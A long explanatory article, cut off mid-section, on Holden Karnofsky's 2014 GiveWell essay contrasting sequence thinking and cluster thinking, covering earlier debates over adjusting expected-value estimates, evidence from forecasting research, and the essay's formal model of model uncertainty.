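# Holden Karnofsky's 2014 essay on sequence thinking and cluster thinking

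## The two ways of reasoning and the dispute behind them, 2011 to 2014

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, an essay on decision-making, on GiveWell's blog in June 2014. In sequence thinking, a person follows one explicit model to whatever conclusion it implies. In cluster thinking, they consult several perspectives and limit the influence of the uncertain ones. Karnofsky argues that cluster thinking tends to produce better decisions, and that sequence thinking is more useful for generating and discussing ideas.

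### GiveWell's comparison problem

GiveWell researches charities and recommends a small number of them to donors, aiming to do as much good as possible per dollar. In its early years, its staff decided in advance which fields to search and disqualified charities outside them. Karnofsky (2011), in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, described a new arm of the research that would consider any giving opportunity, whatever its form or sector. GiveWell Labs would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and donors had committed at least $1 million to it before it had chosen any projects. GiveWell renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, and the organisation that grew out of it is now called Coefficient Giving.

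As its remit widened, GiveWell had to make harder comparisons, and by 2014 it was asking how distributing bednets in sub-Saharan Africa compared with research on high-risk responses to climate change, or with work against the abuse of animals on factory farms. One way to compare such different projects is to estimate the expected value of each by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of achieving nothing has an expected value of ten lives saved.

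Researchers can measure most of what goes into the calculation for bednets, such as the price of a net and the fall in deaths among people who sleep under one. To evaluate climate research, they have to guess the odds that the research will ever matter. To evaluate work on factory farming, they also have to decide how much an animal's suffering counts against a person's, and that judgement alone can put animal welfare far above or far below every other cause. Karnofsky observed that many people in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and time, held a definite view on this question and so either ranked animal welfare first or dismissed it.

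GiveWell rated its options on several criteria, using something like a scale from poor to excellent, and favoured those that did well on more than one. It seriously considered animal suffering, global catastrophes, American intellectual property law and global health at the same time, and expected to recommend grants in several of these areas without settling the underlying questions of value. Karnofsky acknowledged that this looked odd for an organisation devoted to maximising. In theory, a high enough score on one important criterion should make up for any weakness on the others, but GiveWell's method in effect prevented this.

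### The 2011 argument about shaky estimates

Karnofsky had defended part of this practice three years earlier, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued against ranking charities by a rough expected-value estimate alone. One of his examples came from the philosopher Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages donations to highly effective charities. Crouch had considered a deworming charity that spent 74% of its money on deworming programmes. According to a standard reference work, deworming cost $3.40 per disability-adjusted life year, a unit that combines years lost to death and to illness. Crouch reasoned that even if the charity wasted the other 26% of its money, the cost would rise only to $4.60, which still beat most alternatives, so a donor could recommend the charity without investigating the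 rest of its spending. Karnofsky objected that Crouch had allowed for waste but had taken the $3.40 estimate literally.

A donor has reason to adjust an estimate even if it is as likely to be too high as too low. Toby Ord, also of Giving What We Can, illustrated why in a comment under the essay. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on another, because scores of 150 are rare and people often get them partly by luck. Similarly, if outstanding charities are rare, a charity that looks outstanding on a rough estimate is quite likely to be an ordinary one whose estimate was too high. A careful donor therefore moves the estimate towards a prior, which is what the donor believed before seeing it.

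Karnofsky illustrated this with a choice between restaurants. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over a perfect 5 from three. The website BeerAdvocate applied the same intuition to its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site-wide average of 3.66. Under its formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky instead used the likely size of the error in an estimate, with mathematics he had asked Dario Amodei to work out. The larger the error, the closer the final figure stays to the prior.

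GiveWell's follow-up that November, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, argued that if the error grows in proportion to the size of the claim, then beyond a certain point a more impressive claim leads to a lower final estimate. Independent checks that agree with one another reduce the error, so a high claim counts for more. Karnofsky concluded that where information is poor, donors learn more by examining a charity from many angles than by refining one calculation.

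But Karnofsky did not want people to make the adjustment with a formula. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average rating of its beers, but nobody knows how much good charities do per dollar on average, or even whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charitable spending in general. He preferred to set the prior by intuition, which he thought drew on far more experience than he could write down. He also admitted that people could use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want.

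### Why the critics were not satisfied

Some of the disagreement was about what Karnofsky was criticizing. Ord accepted the need for adjustment and said that Giving What We Can already made it informally. He thought the essay failed to distinguish the policy of choosing the option with the highest expected value from the method of calculating that value, and that only bad calculation deserved the criticism. Amodei replied that the practical problem was deep, because expected value could be the right goal and still be the wrong tool, much as nobody would explain the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. Karnofsky agreed with Amodei that the language of expected value was sound in concept but troublesome in practice.

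The prior drew more criticism. Karnofsky had illustrated his argument with a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Carl Shulman, commenting on GiveWell's follow-up, pointed out that under a bell curve, a charity has a one in hundreds of billions chance of being seven standard deviations above average. Someone who held such a prior could never believe that smallpox vaccination or the Green Revolution had done vastly more good than typical projects, no matter how much evidence they saw. Karnofsky conceded that nobody should take the bell curve literally for a quantity like lives saved. He thought a log-normal prior, which makes very large values less rare, was defensible, and that his main conclusions would still hold under it. Ord thought even a log-normal prior made very large values too rare.

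Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion site Less Wrong, made a related complaint in a comment on the copy of GiveWell's essay posted there. One of Karnofsky's charts showed a prior centered around 0 and an estimate centered around 10, with almost no overlap. The formula gave a value in between that was almost impossible under either one. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who finds such a conflict should suspect a mistake in the assumptions and stop averaging.

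In March 2013 a Less Wrong contributor extended the argument in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply defending efforts to prevent human extinction. The prior in Karnofsky's charts made a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10²² times less likely than an average one, so the model almost ruled out extreme results before considering any evidence. The contributor also warned against counting the same scepticism twice. If an analyst has already lowered an estimate because it looked too good to be true, a reader who adjusts the published figure is applying the prior a second time.

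A calculation that David Barry posted under the 2011 essay shows how much the results depended on the prior. Barry started from an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that this figure lay in the best 5% of the range. If the costs of charities working on the disease varied by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity would need about $4,500 to save a life. If they varied only by a factor of ten, it would need about $260. Barry later noticed that the $100 also needed adjusting, but the gap between the two answers came from an assumption that neither GiveWell nor its critics could check.

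These objections showed that Karnofsky had no agreed way to determine how far to adjust a shaky estimate, and the answer in comparisons like bednets against extinction risk depends on the size of that adjustment. None of the objections justifies taking such an estimate at face value, and Ord and the 2013 critic did not try to defend doing so.

Karnofsky wrote in 2014 that some readers had found the earlier framework convincing, some believed it had flaws, and many had not engaged with something so abstract. The new essay was a less formal attempt, with a technical supplement on a separate page. He claimed no originality for it and credited, among others, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who contrasted foxes, who combine many kinds of information, with hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. He also credited Jonah Sinick's preference for many weak arguments over one relatively strong one, Nick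 Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior*, and Christiano's *Beware brittle arguments* (2013). Beckstead and Sinick had both worked at GiveWell, and Beckstead credited Karnofsky with many of the ideas in *Common sense as a prior*.

### Definitions

In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts the conclusion those guesses imply. Karnofsky's 2014 essay gives the pattern as "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X". His model example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them.

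In cluster thinking, a person considers a decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and weighs these conclusions against each other without trying to combine the perspectives into one model. A perspective can be very crude, such as a sense that similar plans have gone badly before, or it can be a highly complex model. Some perspectives are inside views, based on the causes and effects in the case at hand. Others are outside views, based on expert opinion or the record of similar cases.

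How much a perspective can count depends on its robustness, which Karnofsky describes roughly as the odds that its conclusion would stay the same given more information, perspectives or intelligence. He admits that the definition needs refining. A precise estimate can still lack robustness, as when a cost per life saved is given to two decimal places but turns out to be badly wrong when someone checks the data behind it. The opposite of robustness is model uncertainty, the possibility that a model contains a basic mistake or leaves out something important.

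Karnofsky uses the word "sandboxing" for the way a cluster thinker limits the influence of a perspective that lacks robustness. The term comes from computing, where programmers run untrusted software in a closed space so that it cannot damage the rest of the machine. A sandboxed perspective still counts for something, but it cannot determine the decision on its own, however extreme its conclusion. For example, Karnofsky writes that in cluster thinking, a low-certainty argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than it would if the figure were 10.

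A single calculation gives very different results for those two claims. If a donor gives the argument a 1% chance of being right and otherwise counts animal welfare as worth nothing, the 100,000-fold claim makes animal welfare 1,000 times as promising as poverty, while the tenfold claim makes it a tenth as promising. The size of the claim determines which cause looks more promising, even though the donor thinks the claim is 99% likely to be wrong.

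In the discussion below the essay, Karnofsky added that robustness limits how much weight a perspective can have but does not alone determine that weight. A very uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can matter overwhelmingly.

Karnofsky's last term is regression to normality, the idea that the stranger an argument's practical implications are, the more robust its support must be before one takes it seriously. He suggests treating "conventional wisdom is correct" as one more perspective to weigh with the rest. He thinks regression to normality often accompanies cluster thinking but is not a necessary part of it.

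### Vaccination against space colonization

Karnofsky's main example is a choice between two imaginary charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research meant to improve the odds that humans eventually colonize space.

A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar. For A, this means dividing the reduction in a child's risk of death by the cost of a vaccination. For B, it means guessing how much a year of research improves the odds of colonization and how many saved lives colonization would be worth, then multiplying the two guesses and dividing by the yearly budget. The sequence thinker knows these figures are doubtful and lowers them, B's far more than A's.

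| Reason for the discount | Share of A's estimate kept | Share of B's estimate kept |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the estimate itself | 50% | 5% |
| Doubts about the organisation's competence | 50% | 25% |
| Expert opinion favours A | no discount | 20% |
| Charities like A have a better track record | no discount | 5% |
| All discounts together | 25% | 0.0125%, or 1/8,000 |

In Karnofsky's account, B still comes out ahead. He used letters for the estimates and did not multiply out the discounts. Multiplying them out leaves A with a quarter of its original estimate and B with one part in 8,000, so B has the higher estimate whenever its original estimate is more than 2,000 times A's.

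A bar of 2,000 is not high for a project of this kind. Elsewhere in the essay, Karnofsky imagines a goal 200 billion times as important as another. If colonization counted for 200 billion times as much as one child's life, the two charities would be equal only if a dollar given to B were 100 million times less likely to achieve its purpose than a dollar given to A. A further 95% discount on B would raise the bar from 2,000 to 40,000, but a slightly higher guess about the number of future people could cancel that increase.

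A cluster thinker weighs the same facts differently. The calculation for A shows strikingly cheap lifesaving and is unlikely to be badly wrong, which is a major point for A. The calculation for B also looks good, but it is much less certain and gets little weight. B still comes out ahead after all the discounts, which is a point in its favour. But A seems the better organisation, experts seem to prefer it, and charities of its type have done better in the past. The cluster thinker is fairly confident in these three signals and chooses A.

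The two methods differ most clearly in how they treat expert opinion. The sequence thinker includes it as a multiplier of one fifth, which a large enough number elsewhere in the product can outweigh. The cluster thinker weighs expert opinion separately, so no guess about the distant future can reduce its influence. The cluster thinker can also reach a decision without estimating how likely space colonization is or how good it would be.

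Still, the choice of A rests on Karnofsky's own judgements. The essay gives no procedure for scoring robustness, and a cluster thinker who distrusted experts on new technologies, or who thought the record of past charities was a poor guide to basic research, could weigh the same list and pick B.

### Three misreadings

The cluster thinker and the sequence thinker in the essay's example consider the same factors but differ, according to Karnofsky, in how they weigh them. The cluster thinker relies on expected-value calculations for both charities, and the sequence thinker takes account of experts and track records, so the contrast is not simply between calculation and intuition. Karnofsky also doubted that purely sequential thinking was common. The closest example he gave was the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of helping the world by their ratio of benefits to costs. Ben Todd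 objected in the comments that a panel of economists makes the project's final ranking and often departs from the ratios. Karnofsky agreed about the panel but said the ratios still dominated the published reasoning.

A cluster thinker can believe that humans will probably colonize space and still refuse to let that belief determine where they donate. It is therefore another misreading to say that cluster thinkers turn every speculative probability into a tiny one. A sequence thinker, by contrast, has to express doubt by changing a number, for instance by raising the chance of a serious error from 0.00001% to 1%, and then uses the new number as confidently as any other. By default, a sequence thinker also treats a 50% chance that a coin lands heads the same as a 50% chance that Charity B fails for an unforeseen reason. A cluster thinker might accept both figures but would give much less weight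 to a conclusion that depended on the guess about Charity B.

The two methods do not always disagree. Outside views are also uncertain, since experts make mistakes and long-standing trends end, so a sufficiently robust calculation outweighs them even in cluster thinking. Karnofsky thought that some work in science and engineering met that standard, but most of the charity estimates GiveWell had examined by 2011 did not. GiveWell called them extraordinarily rough and had found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such figures for aid.

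## The essay's case for cluster thinking and its uses for sequence thinking, June 2014

In his 2014 essay on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky gives several arguments that cluster thinking should lead to better decisions, though not necessarily truer beliefs. He admits that some of these arguments may be partly equivalent, which weakens the case a little, since overlapping arguments add less support than independent ones.

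### One wrong step in a long argument

Hanson's case for cryonics has ten conditions that must all hold before anyone can usefully revive a frozen person. According to Karnofsky, Hanson gives each condition a probability between 50% and 80%. The first is that civilization survives and keeps growing in technical capability, and *Cryonics Probabilties*, a spreadsheet of such estimates, lists Hanson's figure for it as 80%.

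If each of the ten conditions had a probability of 65%, multiplying them would give a 1.3% chance of revival. If one of them really had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance would fall to about 1 in 5 million, however good the other nine estimates were. The 1.3% estimate would be about as far off if the list left out a condition that unlikely.

People who work through the steps disagree widely. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) reports odds of success ranging from 1:4 to 1:435. Some of the steps raise questions outside technology, such as whether a computer simulation of Hanson would count as Hanson, which was the main question in a July 2010 discussion on the economics site Econlib. One view in that discussion was that a 5% chance of ten more healthy years would justify the cost to Hanson's family, but a 5% chance of a simulation and a one-in-a-million chance of reviving Hanson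 himself would not.

These examples show that a long calculation is fragile. They do not alone show that a donor should limit its weight, because a possible error lowers the estimate much less than a certain one. Someone who sees a 50% chance that one of the ten steps is hopeless should cut the 1.3% to about 0.7%, and a large enough payoff still makes up for that reduction. Karnofsky's argument also requires most errors to be in the same direction. He says people tend to overestimate probabilities and overlook conditions, so they expect too much from unusual plans. He argues that correcting these mistakes is "more likely" to move them back towards normal behaviour than away from it.

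This is plausible for plans that need many things to go right. But a list of conditions usually describes only one route to success, and somebody might revive frozen people by a method Hanson never considered. A low estimate also has more room to rise than to fall. The 1.3% can be too high by at most 1.3 percentage points, but a 10% chance that the true figure is 20% would more than double the average. Karnofsky expects most of a donation's impact to come from effects nobody listed, and some of those would raise the estimate. Omitted factors may push towards normality more often than not, but the essay doesn't count cases to show this.

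He also argues from efficient markets, where so many able people search for bargains that only the most talented can beat the market consistently. An amateur who thinks a stock is underpriced should therefore give that opinion no weight, however large the potential gain. Karnofsky advises people to treat any subject they know little about the same way, and to trust their own reasoning more as they learn.

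But charity lacks the mechanism that makes markets efficient. Traders who find an underpriced stock profit by buying it, which corrects the price, while donors who overlook an excellent charity lose nothing themselves. Karnofsky and his colleagues started GiveWell because they believed they had found a truth that others underrated.

### The evidence from forecasting

Karnofsky thinks that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics combine several models and keep any one of them from dominating. He quotes Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, who worries when a forecast differs radically from those of competitors. Silver quotes Tetlock's remark that foxes do inside their heads what would otherwise take a whole group of hedgehogs. Karnofsky adds that if one component of a system like Silver's differed from the rest by a factor of 10 billion, it would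 probably contain a coding error.

Tetlock's findings come from a study that ran for almost 20 years. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that it included 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts. The experts typically rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing strength or holding its position at the next election. Tetlock placed them on a scale from hedgehog to fox using 13 questions about how they think, reproduced in the blog post *Quiz*. A second post, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, gives the results on a scale where higher scores are better and the average expert scores zero.

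| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |
| Simple projections of each country's recent trend | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Foxes beat hedgehogs, but the statistical models beat both. The best human forecasters could explain about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the models explained 47%. Each model was single and explicit, which is closer in form to sequence thinking. The result means that having many perspectives is no substitute for having one that works, but Karnofsky can accept it, because a model that has performed well on past data is robust and would count heavily in cluster thinking too.

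More perspectives can also do harm. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, describes an exercise in which Tetlock split the question of whether Canada would break up into many detailed scenarios. The experts' probabilities should have added up to 1, but they came to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' came to 2.09. After they had adjusted their figures to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

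In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) later found little difference between the two types. They followed 743 people through a two-year forecasting tournament with 199 questions about world events. The forecasters rated themselves as foxes or hedgehogs on a single question, a cruder measure than Tetlock's. The hedgehogs made slightly larger errors, but the correlation was only 0.09, which Mellers and colleagues did not count as significant. Errors were much smaller among people who frequently revised their forecasts, with a correlation of −0.49.

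The tournament supports Karnofsky better on another point. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a probability course that taught them to take the outside view and to average several estimates. These forecasters were more accurate than the rest, and so were those assigned to teams.

The best evidence for his comparison comes from research on combining forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than fifty years of this research in *Forecast combinations* and considered it well established that combined forecasts are, on average, substantially better than the individual forecasts that go into them.

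Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States are a clear example. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, including one that combined the forecasts of the others. The combined model had 39% less error than a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at their latest level, and the best individual model had 37% less. The combined model was the only one to beat the baseline in every location, although it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model. Its forecasts tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling.

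The researchers combined these forecasts in a way that resembles sandboxing. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, they took the median, which one extreme forecast can barely move. Cluster thinking also requires giving more weight to more robust perspectives, and the research offers less support for that. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted average often does better than a sophisticated weighting scheme that should be superior in theory. Combining forecasts also helps less when they draw on the same information, because they tend to share the same errors, which averaging does not remove.

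Combining views does not always favour caution either. Suppose three advisers start from even odds, and each has separate evidence that raises the probability of success to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces of evidence would put the probability at about 93%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) showed that even the best weighted average is under-confident when forecasters hold very different information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that moving the average closer to 0% or 100% has generally improved it, although teams of top forecasters, who share what they know, needed little or no adjustment. The caution in cluster thinking therefore comes from its limit on uncertain arguments and from regression to normality, and the evidence for combining forecasts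 does not support either of them.

Regression to normality may work better for some questions than for others. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If so, expecting things to stay normal would help people forecast next year's election but mislead them about something like space colonization.

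Tetlock's remark about foxes also depends on one person being able to imitate a group. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) tested a similar idea by showing people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asking how many they had seen. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and averaging across people improved it more. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, each person's guesses were so alike that averaging them no longer helped. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an earlier experiment in which a second guess was more useful if people made it three weeks after the first. Counting asterisks is very different from choosing charities, but a donor probably gains less from considering five perspectives alone than from consulting five people who reason differently.

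The greatest difference between forecasting and GiveWell's work came up in the comments on the essay. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that machine learning, where programmers routinely combine models, might offer lessons. Ben Kuhn named several methods and thought AdaBoost was the closest to how people combine models. Cotton-Barratt replied that these methods learn from known answers, and donors generally have none they trust. Kuhn asked how anyone could choose between models except by how well they fit what has already happened. Cotton-Barratt answered that donors often have data for parts of a model but not for the whole, because they are trying to predict something nobody has measured.

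Researchers could score the COVID-19 models every week, but nobody can check GiveWell's comparison of bednets with climate research that way, so results can't show which of its perspectives deserve more weight. The forecasting evidence supports consulting several independent perspectives and distrusting one that differs wildly from the others, but GiveWell can't use it to set the weights.

### Fallible minds, harmful means and unforeseen effects

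Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a drunk person or a young child who has thought of an argument for jumping from a height. A sequence thinker in that state could give the argument less weight because of their impairment, but would have to estimate how much less with the same impaired mind. A cluster thinker sets an absolute limit on the weight of an uncertain argument, so they would follow the ordinary rule against jumping however large the supposed benefit. Karnofsky accepts that the analogy is weaker for people who reason unusually well, but warns that it is easy to overrate oneself. Tetlock's experts overrated themselves, since events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

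But a drunk person also has to judge robustness, and may feel sure that the case for jumping is robust. Cluster thinking protects them only if the limit does not depend on that judgement, as when someone decides while sober never to do anything dangerous and unusual after drinking. A sequence thinker could adopt the same rule after calculating in advance that people who follow it do better. The example is a good argument for fixing some limits beforehand, but a weaker one for weighing perspectives by how robust they seem at the time.

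A similar problem affects the argument about ends and means. Karnofsky thinks that some violent fanatics used sequence thinking, letting one overriding goal justify terrible acts, and he mentions damage that people have justified by Marxist reasoning. He thinks causing near and clear harm can sometimes be right, but worse means require a more robust case for the ends. He concedes that a fanatic can overestimate the robustness of a doctrine, and that regression to normality can encourage conformity to bad beliefs. In a society that accepts slavery, for example, conventional wisdom would count against the abolitionist.

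Karnofsky also believes that most of the impact of donations comes from unknown unknowns, factors the person deciding has not thought of. These include flow-through effects, the later consequences of a direct benefit, such as whatever a child does after surviving malaria. A calculation cannot include unforeseen effects, but Karnofsky thinks outside views often predict whether they will be good or bad. In his experience, actions that respect common-sense morality tend to have good unexpected results, and actions that violate it tend to have bad ones. He also treats expert opinion as a sign of which conclusion the arguments he has not yet heard would support. He offers these as impressions and cites no record of cases. They are more believable for familiar kinds of action, where people have seen many outcomes, than for new ones such as research on space colonization.

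Karnofsky expects his last argument, about learning, to persuade the fewest readers. He believes sequence thinkers tend to settle on a best guess and act on it when they should keep looking for reasons to change it. Their calculations depend on a few numbers, such as the value of space colonization, that are often the hardest to learn about. The calculations also make the options look so far apart in value that further study seems pointless. To cluster thinkers, most uncertain decisions look close, so almost anything they learn could matter. People who promote speculative ideas also have to investigate more to persuade cluster thinkers.

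A sequence thinker can avoid this by estimating the value of further research and including it in the calculation. Beckstead strengthened the argument in the comments by pointing out that when two serious perspectives disagree, there is often something to learn about one of them. Cotton-Barratt, like Yudkowsky, wanted people whose models conflict to check their assumptions. Karnofsky agreed that this was often useful. But cluster thinking does not require it, because a person can weigh two conflicting conclusions and choose without finding out which one is wrong.

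### Rationalization and one-sided comparisons

Karnofsky had noticed that intelligent cluster thinkers, when asked for their reasons, sometimes give only one, and it is unconvincing. He suspected they were weighing many outside views they could not easily put into words. Helen Toner replied in the comments on GiveWell's blog that this looks very much like rationalization, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. She asked how anyone could tell the two apart.

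Karnofsky answered that it was often hard and that he made mistakes in both directions. Until he had thought about a case at length, he gave the other person's view an intermediate weight, and he wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss people who were credible on other grounds. Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. Someone with ten arguments can lose one and still feel safe with the other nine, since critics rarely have the patience to refute several at once. He suggested that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the rest whenever one is seriously weakened.

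Karnofsky agreed about the danger but added that people can rationalize with sequence thinking too. In the essay, he wrote that guesses about uncertain quantities often let people reach whatever conclusion they wish. But a critic can see a bad guess in a written calculation. Critics can't examine perspectives and weights that cluster thinkers keep in their heads, and the thinkers themselves can change the weights without noticing. Beckstead's remedy depends on cluster thinkers being honest with themselves. Writing the perspectives down before deciding would help, but Karnofsky found many of his own hard to put into words.

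Carl Shulman doubted that sequence thinking caused the enormous gaps between causes. He thought the gaps often arose because people worked out the greatest possible gains for one cause but not for another. An analyst might assume political campaigning for one cause and direct services for the other, or count future generations for only one of them. Shulman argued that the leading causes would not differ by a factor of 10 billion if each got its most favourable case. In Karnofsky's example, the children whom Charity A vaccinates will also affect later generations, and a fair comparison with space colonization would have to include those effects.

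Karnofsky agreed that this would bring the estimates closer together but thought it was hard to say by how much. A donor would still have to guess the flow-through effects of bednets or the chance of preventing human extinction, and reasonable guesses differ enough to change the result. He also said that cluster thinking had made him sceptical of huge differences before he had thought about flow-through effects. He believed cluster thinking leaves more margin for error because fewer things have to be right. Shulman's method is still the better way to find out why two estimates are so far apart, and a cluster thinker can use it before deciding how much weight the estimates deserve.

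### Why the world needs more sequence thinking

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for making choices, but he writes that the world has a greater shortage of sequence thinking. He thinks that people in effective altruism regress too little to normality and that most other people do it far too much. Someone who follows an argument without asking what experts or tradition would say can arrive at an idea that nobody else has had. Karnofsky at first resisted several such ideas, including that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones and that letting people move across borders to work could bring large gains. He took them for naive chains of logic, but later learned that their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought.

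Sequence thinking is also easier to discuss, because other people can challenge each step. Karnofsky believed that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably done more good by making its staff clarify and debate their views than by showing that some top charities were better than others. Sequence thinking can also lead to deeper understanding. In his experience, people who rely on it ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it better than most, while those who rely on cluster thinking start with reasonable views and improve less with study. A person needs to know how things work in a radically new situation, because patterns from familiar cases are little help there.

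A calculation also guards against scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a large problem as a small one. This benefit conflicts with sandboxing. Karnofsky answered in the comments that some people should investigate problems that seem enormous and make the case for them more robust, so that cluster thinkers can give them more weight.

Cluster thinking also depends on sequence thinking because expert opinion is one of its main inputs, and Karnofsky notes that experts usually form their opinions partly by reasoning in sequence. If everyone deferred to everyone else, agreement among experts would contain little independent information, and the forecasting research suggests that combining their views would then achieve little.

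Karnofsky therefore recommends using sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to make decisions. GiveWell would trace how a charity's work leads to its results and estimate the cost per life saved, then give those figures limited weight in its final recommendation. When a cluster thinker finds no flaw in an argument but still gives it little weight, it can help to offer more evidence for a number that both sides already accept, or an unrelated reason for the same conclusion. Karnofsky took the case for giving to poor countries more seriously after he learned that people he respected agreed with it, that sceptical estimates of the cost per life saved were still impressive, and that aid agencies had helped eradicate smallpox.

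### Betting on ideas that are probably flawed

Karnofsky would act on a new idea that cluster thinking rejects if doing so helps people test and improve it and does not get in the way of a more promising one. He thinks most new ideas are flawed, but many contain an important insight that people discover only if someone promotes the idea and exposes it to criticism. An organisation based on such an idea can therefore be worth starting if it is good at learning. Acting quietly on the same idea might do more harm than good, because nobody would learn from it.

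His example is GiveWell. In 2006 and 2007 its methods were primitive and its estimates of the cost per life saved were too optimistic, so donors who followed its recommendations did less good than GiveWell estimated. But donations traceable to GiveWell increased its influence, and it later improved. Karnofsky says the founders expected to be wrong about many things, especially their theories of how to influence donors. They tested their views from as many angles as they could, and visited a recommended charity's work in the field without knowing which of their beliefs the trip would affect.

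He applies the same rule to his own life. He will promote Peter Singer's argument that people should give far more to charity, but he does not give as much as it literally demands. Someone with few resources might make only one or two bets of this kind. An organisation that influences as much money as GiveWell can make many, which is another reason for it to support several causes at once.

GiveWell is a favourable example, because Karnofsky chose it after it had succeeded. Founders of failed organisations could have described their plans in the same terms, and almost any new organisation can say that it intends to learn. His second condition also requires people to judge which of several untested ideas is most promising, and they have little basis for that judgement except the kind of speculative reasoning whose influence cluster thinking is supposed to limit.

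## The formal model and the objections to limiting an argument's weight, June to October 2014

The 2014 essay explains only in words why uncertain arguments should have limited influence. In a technical supplement, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) tried to show this with probabilities. He hoped the mathematics would make his reasoning easier to criticize and warned that the model might be badly flawed. Over the next four months, readers found several problems with the model, some of which also apply to the essay.

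### Two bets with the same expected value

The supplement begins with two bets. In one, a person wins $100 if a fair coin lands heads. In the other, they make $100 if a business they have invested in goes public. They know very little about the business, so they guess that the chance is 60% and lower their estimate to 50% to be cautious. Both bets have an expected value of $50.

Karnofsky thinks the person should be more hesitant about the business, because they usually have other ways of judging a bet. Suppose only a third of their past bets have paid off. That record is almost irrelevant to a fair coin, but it suggests that their guess about the business is too high. They could reasonably bet on the coin and not on the business.

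The supplement treats each perspective as a model that puts a value on an action. The action's expected value according to model i is eᵢ, and uᵢ is a standard deviation that measures how much that value might change if the person improved the model, for instance by adding a missing factor. If the improved value follows a bell curve, it has about a two-thirds chance of falling within uᵢ of eᵢ. For the coin, uᵢ is close to zero, and for the business it is large.

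If all the models follow bell curves and their errors are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is:

(Σ eᵢ/uᵢ²) / (Σ 1/uᵢ²)

This is an average with each model weighted by 1/uᵢ², so a model with twice the uncertainty gets a quarter of the weight.

Suppose a donor estimates from general experience of charities that a donation is worth 10, with an uncertainty of 5, and a speculative calculation gives a value of 1,000,000. The combined estimate then depends on how uncertain the calculation is.

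| Uncertainty of the calculation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | about 10.3 |
| 1,000 | about 35 |
| 100 | about 2,500 |

The formula has no built-in maximum. If the uncertainty stayed at 1,000 and the claim rose to 1 billion, the combined estimate would rise from 35 to about 25,000. An extreme claim loses its influence only if its uncertainty grows with its size.

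Karnofsky had assumed in GiveWell's November 2011 follow-up that uncertainty grows in proportion to the size of the claim. Ord doubted in the comments that it grows so fast, and suggested that it might grow with the square root of the claim. In the example above, square-root growth would let the combined estimate approach 35 but never pass it, and with any slower growth a large enough claim could raise the estimate without limit. Karnofsky replied that with proportional growth, the chance that the charity is really no better than average stays the same however large the claim is. With square-root growth, a donor who heard a rough claim of 1,000,000 would have to treat that possibility as practically nonexistent. His assumption is therefore more sensible for rough guesses, but it is a judgement about how people make guesses and does not follow from the formula.

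### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises an enormous benefit in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can always promise a benefit large enough to have a huge expected value despite its tiny probability.

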